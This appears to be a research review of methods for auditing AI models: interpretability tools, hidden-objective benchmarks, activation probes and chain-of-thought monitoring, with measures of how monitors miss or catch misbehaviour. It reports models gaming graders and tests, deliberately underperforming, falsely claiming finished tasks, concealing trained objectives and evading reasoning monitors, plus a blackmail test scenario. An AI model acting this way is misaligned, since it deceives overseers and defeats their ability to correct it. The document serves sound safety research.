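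Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Maps from GradCAM and from plain gradients, which measure how much a slight change in a pixel affects the output, did change.

In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. The network could only guess on new images. Yet the maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the attribution theorem, still showed the outline of the handwritten digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the shape of the digit remains visible even if the gradients are noise. An edge detector, a classical filter that uses no model, produced very similar pictures.

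*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work arguing that the results of these tests depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed when researchers put several objects into one picture. A method that fails the original test may therefore still suit some purposes. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a saliency map can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong about what they do.

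### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a subtler secret than a blank network by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a person. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described such mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

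Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find the objective.

Four teams are a very small sample, and the successful ones had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not establish that outsiders need white-box access. The training data may have mattered more than the weights, because it contained documents describing the reward models' mistakes in plain English, and no such documents would exist for a flaw that arose by accident.

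### AuditBench

Human teams are also expensive, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams and 56 models instead of one.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Some models learned only to imitate evasive answers, while others also received a penalty for disclosing the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours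 with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of discouraging disclosure gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could chat with its target and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. At the end it named ten behaviours the target might have, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs.

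| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| The target writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Openings that the target's answer had to start with, written by a helper model | No | 51.6% |
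| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need access to the model's weights. They worked because the helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and then imitated evasive answers. On the models penalised for confessing, the agent's success rate was more than three percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest targets had learned from demonstrations and were also penalised for confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

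Despite these averages, some tools worked well on particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because it could base its questions on features about regulation and criticism of government. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No tool that used the internals helped the agent find this, but having the target write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then investigated that connection.

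A tool can also find the right evidence without the agent understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder displayed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the truth, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow the gap, and agents much better than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

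The scoring does not penalise wrong guesses, so the benchmark yields miss rates but no false-positive rate. This limits the use of its results in a real audit. An agent that must always name ten behaviours will name ten even for a harmless model, and someone would have to investigate them all.

### From activations to labelled features

For several years, researchers in this field placed their greatest hopes in sparse autoencoders, and the arguments for and against them depend on how they work. To train one, a researcher first runs a large amount of text through a model and records the activations at one layer. In Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, this gives 3,584 numbers for each token. A single number is usually hard to interpret because many concepts share the same numbers.

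The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one, with between 16,000 and a million entries in the versions that Google released for this model. Almost all the entries are zero for any given token. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the few that are not. In the basic design, with x as the original activations,

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ + c

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts everything else (the lists eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c) to make this quantity small:

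‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. The second term has side effects, such as making active features look weaker than they are. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a design that reduces these side effects. Other designs keep only the strongest features.

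The features start out without labels, so researchers usually have a language model label feature i from the passages on which zᵢ is highest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for features that could detect the phrase "living room". One of the top eight features got the label "mentions of living rooms". Another got a label about objects and materials in scientific experiments, and it ranked in the top eight because it happened to be more active in the examples that contained the phrase.

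Neither training nor labelling checks that these features are the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the right features, using artificial data built from known ones. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A developer who looked only at the second figure would think the autoencoder was working fairly well. Real activations may be easier or harder than artificial ones, but given these results, the absence of a feature for a concept can't support the claim that the model lacks that concept.

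### Simpler probes and the case for keeping autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests for guardrails. In a comparison reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B. They then tested the probes on new datasets with disguises not used in training. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains.

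An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect on the new data. A probe that used the single best feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. It too did worse, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information about harmful intent.

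Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they chose whichever of several simple methods did best on a validation set, then repeated the selection with probes built on sparse autoencoders added to the options. An autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on fresh data fell slightly. They had expected autoencoders to do better when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no average improvement there either. Plain probes did better when the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language.

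Google DeepMind's team then moved away from research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by results.

Autoencoders can turn up something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known target. Smith and colleagues used autoencoder features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a probe might have learned to detect brackets. They still recommend autoencoders for exploring mysterious failures. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover flaws in datasets, which weakens the argument for autoencoders but doesn't refute it. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*,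 Kantamneni and Engels call it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of autoencoders, as long as nobody confuses that with believing in the current one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers in the company's fellows programme still described autoencoders as a valuable tool.

Auditors may not need the second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the model's own neurons instead. These detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For known hazards, simple probes remain the strongest baseline, and activation probes are now the first layer of the internal monitoring described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

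### Descriptions of activations in plain language

A newer method skips the list of features and produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds, so the pair minimises

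average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the activation, V the copy that writes and R the copy that rebuilds. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout approach: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly.

The second copy can recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations from the finished descriptions. In principle, the descriptions could be a private code between the two copies that only looks like English. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations were only slightly less accurate, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

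The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes are right more often than specifics, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. A description may also include claims about what the model intends or suspects, and these could be more or less accurate than the claims about the text.

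One experiment tested a text description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations when the model was about to complete a rhyme. The description indicated that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". Researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time. The description had therefore captured, though imperfectly, something that influences the output.

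They also tested the new method on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. Auditing agents using the method found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. This removes part of the doubt about the original experiment, in which the successful teams had that data.

### Internal evidence that a model recognises a test

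Developers now use such methods before they release a model. One of the main uses is to detect evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute found that this awareness already threatens the validity of some audits. A model sometimes states the suspicion in its written reasoning, but it can also have the suspicion without stating it.

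One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model resorts to blackmail when it learns, in a simulated company, that an engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair. In one run Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", so its good behaviour in that run is weaker evidence than it seemed of how it would act outside a test.

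A vivid phrase could be invented, as the Korean source was, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure rises and falls when it should. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations in ways that should alter its belief that it was being tested, and rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. The measure moved as predicted each time, even in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

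The measure is also quite sensitive. It takes 50 random tokens from a transcript and counts the transcript as "aware" if the description of any one of them refers to a test. An automated grader judges whether each description does so, and it agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions. If the other 3% were all random false alarms, the measure would flag about 78% of ordinary transcripts by chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Random false alarms therefore seem rare in ordinary use, at least for coding.

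To show that a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, researchers have to remove that awareness and run the test again. Even a perfect measure of awareness would not show its effect. Anthropic's researchers tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When they suppressed internal representations linked to being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cites Anthropic's work on that model in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on the team's change of direction.

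Internal evidence has also helped explain why a model broke a rule. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing, describes a case from training in which the model was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its visible text didn't explain why, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. Anyone who read the program carefully could have found the macro, so the internal evidence mainly added a motive.

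This kind of evidence is becoming more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks in the long term to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its system card, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations has become more urgent, which is true but doesn't show that such monitoring works well enough. Taylor and colleagues judged in May 2026 that the simplest methods, such as linear probes, were starting to enter production use, while more advanced ones were not mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

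### What an audit that finds nothing is worth

It is natural to think that finding a mechanism proves it exists, while failing to find one proves little. The second half is right unless the auditor knows the miss rate. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden flaw, and that the audit never accuses a sound model. If it misses a share m of flawed ones, then after a clean result

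P(flaw) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

AuditBench gives some values for m. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, so m is 0.134, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 1.5%. In the hardest group the average tool missed 77.8%, so m is 0.778, and a clean audit lowers the probability only to 8%. The models in both groups had the same behaviours and differed only in how they had learned them and learned to hide them. Auditors of a real model do not know which group it resembles, so they cannot estimate m to within a factor of five.

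Running several tools helps if they miss different things. In AuditBench, the agent with Petri's summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found that a model was withholding information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

Methods also produce false findings. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The evidence for a finding is strong when altering the supposed mechanism changes the behaviour, as in the rabbit and mouse examples.

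A discovery about a guardrail is also more useful when it reveals a flaw, because finding the mechanism that produces a refusal would not show that it acts on every harmful request or that nothing else in the model can override it. For example, "unlearning" is a guardrail that aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and developers usually judge it by whether the model now fails questions on the subject. By tracing individual neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide that knowledge rather than remove it, which a question-and-answer test could have missed.

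### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these miss rates come from deliberately planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that such flaws are too easy to find, because brief training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of the model. A flaw that emerges gradually over a long training run may be more diffuse. Shone and Dunlap find planted behaviours by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, but a model with a natural flaw may have no clean original to compare with.

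AuditBench's models were trained to keep their secrets, whereas most natural flaws come without such training. But the models could confess before that training, so they evidently knew about their own behaviour. Jordan Taylor, who led the AI Security Institute's study, considers flaws that a model is unaware of much harder to catch, such as an isolated backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue). An inspector of guardrails would most like to rule out a refusal that switches off on a secret cue, but none of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is of this kind. In an earlier experiment that came closer to a guardrail problem, the institute built models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify them.

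Natural flaws can sometimes provide a known answer too, if someone later finds their cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or Arabic to people writing in English. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native speaker of the other language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, searched the data, and found such examples.

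One such success is not enough to estimate a miss rate, since researchers are more likely to publish the cases they solve. But Lindsey reports that Anthropic increasingly uses interpretability to investigate real incidents, including its models' cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. If developers recorded every investigation, including those in which a method pointed to the wrong cause or to none, outsiders could begin to estimate how often these methods miss flaws that nobody planted.

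## Experiments on reading a model's written reasoning

Anyone who can read English can read a chain of thought, whereas studying activations takes special tools and white-box access. On a hard task, a model may write thousands of words before it answers, including attempted approaches, notes on its mistakes and occasionally a statement that it is about to cheat. This text explains the model's behaviour if it reflects what causes that behaviour, and a runtime monitor can use it if a second model can read it before the first one acts. Researchers test both uses much as they test other explanation methods, by setting up situations in which they already know what influenced the model.

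### Text a model needs and text it merely writes

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and it tends to write it out even on tasks where it doesn't need to.

A transformer produces one token at a time, and for each token the numbers pass through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token back in at the first layer. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's memory.

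An agent trying to break into a hospital's records system will probably have to write down what it has tried and what it plans next. But an agent that claims to have finished a backup it never ran only has to write a false sentence. If its chain of thought mentions the lie, it does so out of habit, and the model could lose that habit without getting worse at lying.

A model's written reasoning can also contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final results, and they usually don't grade the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before hacking or sabotaging a task.

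Written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the model needs it to complete the task. The model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings, although its training on human writing makes this unlikely by default. It could also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations.

### The hint experiment

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

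*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported an early experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every example question was (A). These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers. One mentioned the bias, and the rest justified the wrong answer using the content of the question.

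Those models came before training for long reasoning, and such training might have made the text more honest. Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models in environments where they could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the environments their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

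These results weaken the case for using a chain of thought as an explanation. They are less damaging for monitoring, because copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, so the experiment measures only whether a model tends to mention the hint. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, and add that most of them use simple question-answering tasks. A model that leaves out a hint three times out of four may still have to write out its reasoning to carry out a long attack.

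### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. By monitorability they mean whether a monitor can correctly predict a particular property of the model's behavior, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on the monitor as well as the model, since even a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

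OpenAI's basic score is

score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-positive rate).

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score does not depend on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that cheats rarely. For the same reason, a monitor can score well even if most of its alarms would be false in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rare.

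Hint experiments need a more complicated version because models sometimes choose the hinted answer by luck. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options that the model cannot answer. Without a hint it guesses, and chooses D in 25% of runs. With a hint pointing to D, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it chooses D in

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of runs.

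The model answers D in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% of runs with it. The researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, but the 60-point increase means it caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs. The monitor therefore gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

Suppose it flags only 60%. Its sensitivity is then 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. Suppose also that it correctly raises no alarm in 98% of the runs without a hint, and in 95% of the hinted runs that ended in another answer. The score multiplies the sensitivity by the geometric mean of these two figures:

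0.85 × √(0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.82.

The monitor is told in both conditions that the model received the hint, so it can't score well just by noticing which prompt contained one.

This scoring is generous. In the example, the hint caused 80 of every 85 D answers, or 94%, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a full score. Guan and colleagues recommend questions on which the model rarely reaches the hinted answer by chance, such as open-ended ones, because they make the scoring less generous.

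They also use tests without hints. Some are mathematics and physics problems for which experts listed every known route to the solution. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly took one of those routes, and the monitor has to find it in the text. Others are programming tasks that are impossible to do honestly, so a model whose program passes the checks must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

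Guan and colleagues found that, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that saw only the reasoning, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Developers can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with better monitorability. This takes more computation, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

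The clearest failures came from tasks in which the model's tools did not work. Some models claimed to have finished anyway, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the lie. In the other misbehaviour tests, the few misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels. This pattern fits the distinction between reasoning that a model needs to write down and reasoning that it writes down by habit, since falsely claiming to have finished a task takes almost no reasoning.

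In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the test datasets and the code for the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can use them fully only on models whose complete reasoning they can see. Guan and colleagues had left out Google's Gemini models and the Claude 4 series because the developers' interfaces supplied only summaries of the reasoning.

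### Why the signal is fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, argue that developers should use chain-of-thought monitoring but not count on it continuing to work. They say the properties that make a chain of thought informative are side effects of how developers train models today.

Grading the reasoning directly is the most obvious danger. If a developer penalises a model for writing "Let's hack", the model may stop hacking or just stop writing the sentence. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained some models this way, and their tests detected the damage. Training the answer to look good may have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. And when a model learns only from whether its results are correct, nothing keeps its reasoning close to ordinary English.

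A new architecture could also remove the need for text. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, warns about models that can feed their internal numbers back in for more processing and agents that exchange such numbers instead of messages. It wants companies to report how far their architectures allow this and to have outsiders verify the reports.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They make no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but a developer embarrassed by those reports might start training the model to write reasoning that looks safe. Showing the reasoning to auditors carries the same risk, though a smaller one, because an auditor can agree to keep it confidential.

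### From little control to more control

In March 2026 the evidence was still fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on over 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. The models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. The reasoning often included a statement that it was breaking the instruction, but the text that followed still broke it.

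Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open-weight model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Models had slightly more control when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, and began to report it for new models. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a plan, which a model might be better or worse at.

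The findings changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Astra's control score was 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote reasoning of the same length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Forkast reports that when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the previous model.

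OpenAI says it mostly found this by instructing the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is a reasonable reading, but less reassuring if models can do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI's independent review found the same problem. According to The Stack, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that Astra "can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

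### Why unwritten reasoning improves

In November, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what affects how well models reason without writing and how well they control their written reasoning, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

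The result on pretraining is more worrying because developers can choose not to grade chains of thought, but they are unlikely to give up better pretraining, which is a main way of making models more capable. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Their result on reinforcement learning also limits what anyone can conclude from the March result, in which the small model lost control during such training, because the effect evidently depends on the model or the training.

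*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) is the main evidence that a decline in monitorability is not inevitable for every model. It describes a way to train a model so that its reasoning retains as much information as possible about its eventual output. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at evading one. The method restored much of the monitorability that earlier training had damaged, and it also made undamaged models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. However, it addresses reasoning text that lacks information, and a developer would still have to apply it to a frontier model and check that the added text reflects the model's real reasons.

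### The Institute's December measurements

After its May warning about oversight, AISI began tracking monitorability in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises these findings for a general audience.

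One study measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The researchers give the model mathematics problems, have it answer without writing any working, and estimate how long a strong competition student would need for the hardest problems it can solve. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a figure of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

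An outside test gives a similar but very uncertain figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks and estimated that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. But Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests were too easy to find its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. For the short-answer tests, this lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. Dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's performance did not vary gave about 9 minutes.

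Even the lowest of these is well above the 3 minutes the same group had estimated for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the group had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 by the end of the decade.

A time limit measured on mathematics does not carry over to other tasks. Astra's limit was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 28 seconds for crosswords and 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle. Nobody has published a limit for planning a cyberattack, which is the figure a monitor's designer would want.

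AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies to models given explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use. When a monitor had access only to the models' actions in simulated tests, recent models also evaded it more often than earlier ones did.

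Evaluation awareness complicates all these measurements. In one series of tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Monitorability measured in a test may therefore be higher or lower than it is in use.

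AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What clean reasoning shows about a guardrail

When a model refuses the request about the hospital and its chain of thought cites the developer's policy on cyberattacks, the policy may not have caused the refusal. In the hint experiments, models often wrote plausible arguments for answers that had another cause. Changing the request and running it again, as in the word-removal test, gives better evidence of the cause.

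When an agent has complied with a request, the inspector wants to know whether clean reasoning means that nothing prohibited happened. The written reasoning is more useful for this question, as the outside test of Astra shows. The researchers had Astra monitor records of agents that might be carrying out sabotage, without letting it write any reasoning before judging. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw both reasoning and actions, and 54% when it saw only actions. GPT-5.5, a weaker model, caught 99% and 56%. A more capable monitor therefore did not make up for the missing reasoning, though one that could reason before judging might have done better on actions alone.

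Suppose 1 run in 100 involves sabotage. At these rates, the chance of sabotage after a clean verdict is about 1 in 210 if the monitor sees only actions, and about 1 in 10,000 if it also sees the reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade a monitor reading its reasoning, the monitor missed 89% of cases at best. With that miss rate and the same false-positive rate, the chance of sabotage after a clean verdict is about 1 in 110, almost unchanged from the starting rate. The three figures come from different tests and are not a forecast for any product, but they show that the value of clean reasoning as evidence depends mostly on whether the model is trying to hide something. Developers cannot determine that by reading the reasoning, which is one reason they are interested in monitors that read activations.

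Reading a model's written reasoning adds little for some guardrails, such as a block on unapproved tool calls or a classifier that looks for weapons instructions. It matters most when a permitted action and a prohibited one look alike from outside.

Deliberate underperformance is the clearest case in which a monitor needs to read the model's reasoning. Developers decide which guardrails a model needs partly by testing what it can do, so a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge on purpose may get weaker guardrails than it should. A monitor that sees only the wrong answer cannot tell it from an honest mistake. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, a model had read that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and its reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong." When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, its deliberate underperformance went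 undetected.

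## Experiments on activation probes and content classifiers

A monitor that reads a model's activations can work even when the model writes nothing down. Google uses such monitors in its Gemini models, and Anthropic has tried them on a month of real requests to Claude. They usually work with classifiers that read text. Developers have published error rates for both, and these depend heavily on how a monitor combines its evidence, who labelled its training examples and what happens when it is slow.

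### From activations to a verdict

Let h be the list of activations at one layer for one token. A linear probe, the kind that beat sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful intent, consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b. It computes the score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

With only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, −1, 2) and b = −1 would give a score of s = 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 (here 0.95), and the monitor raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

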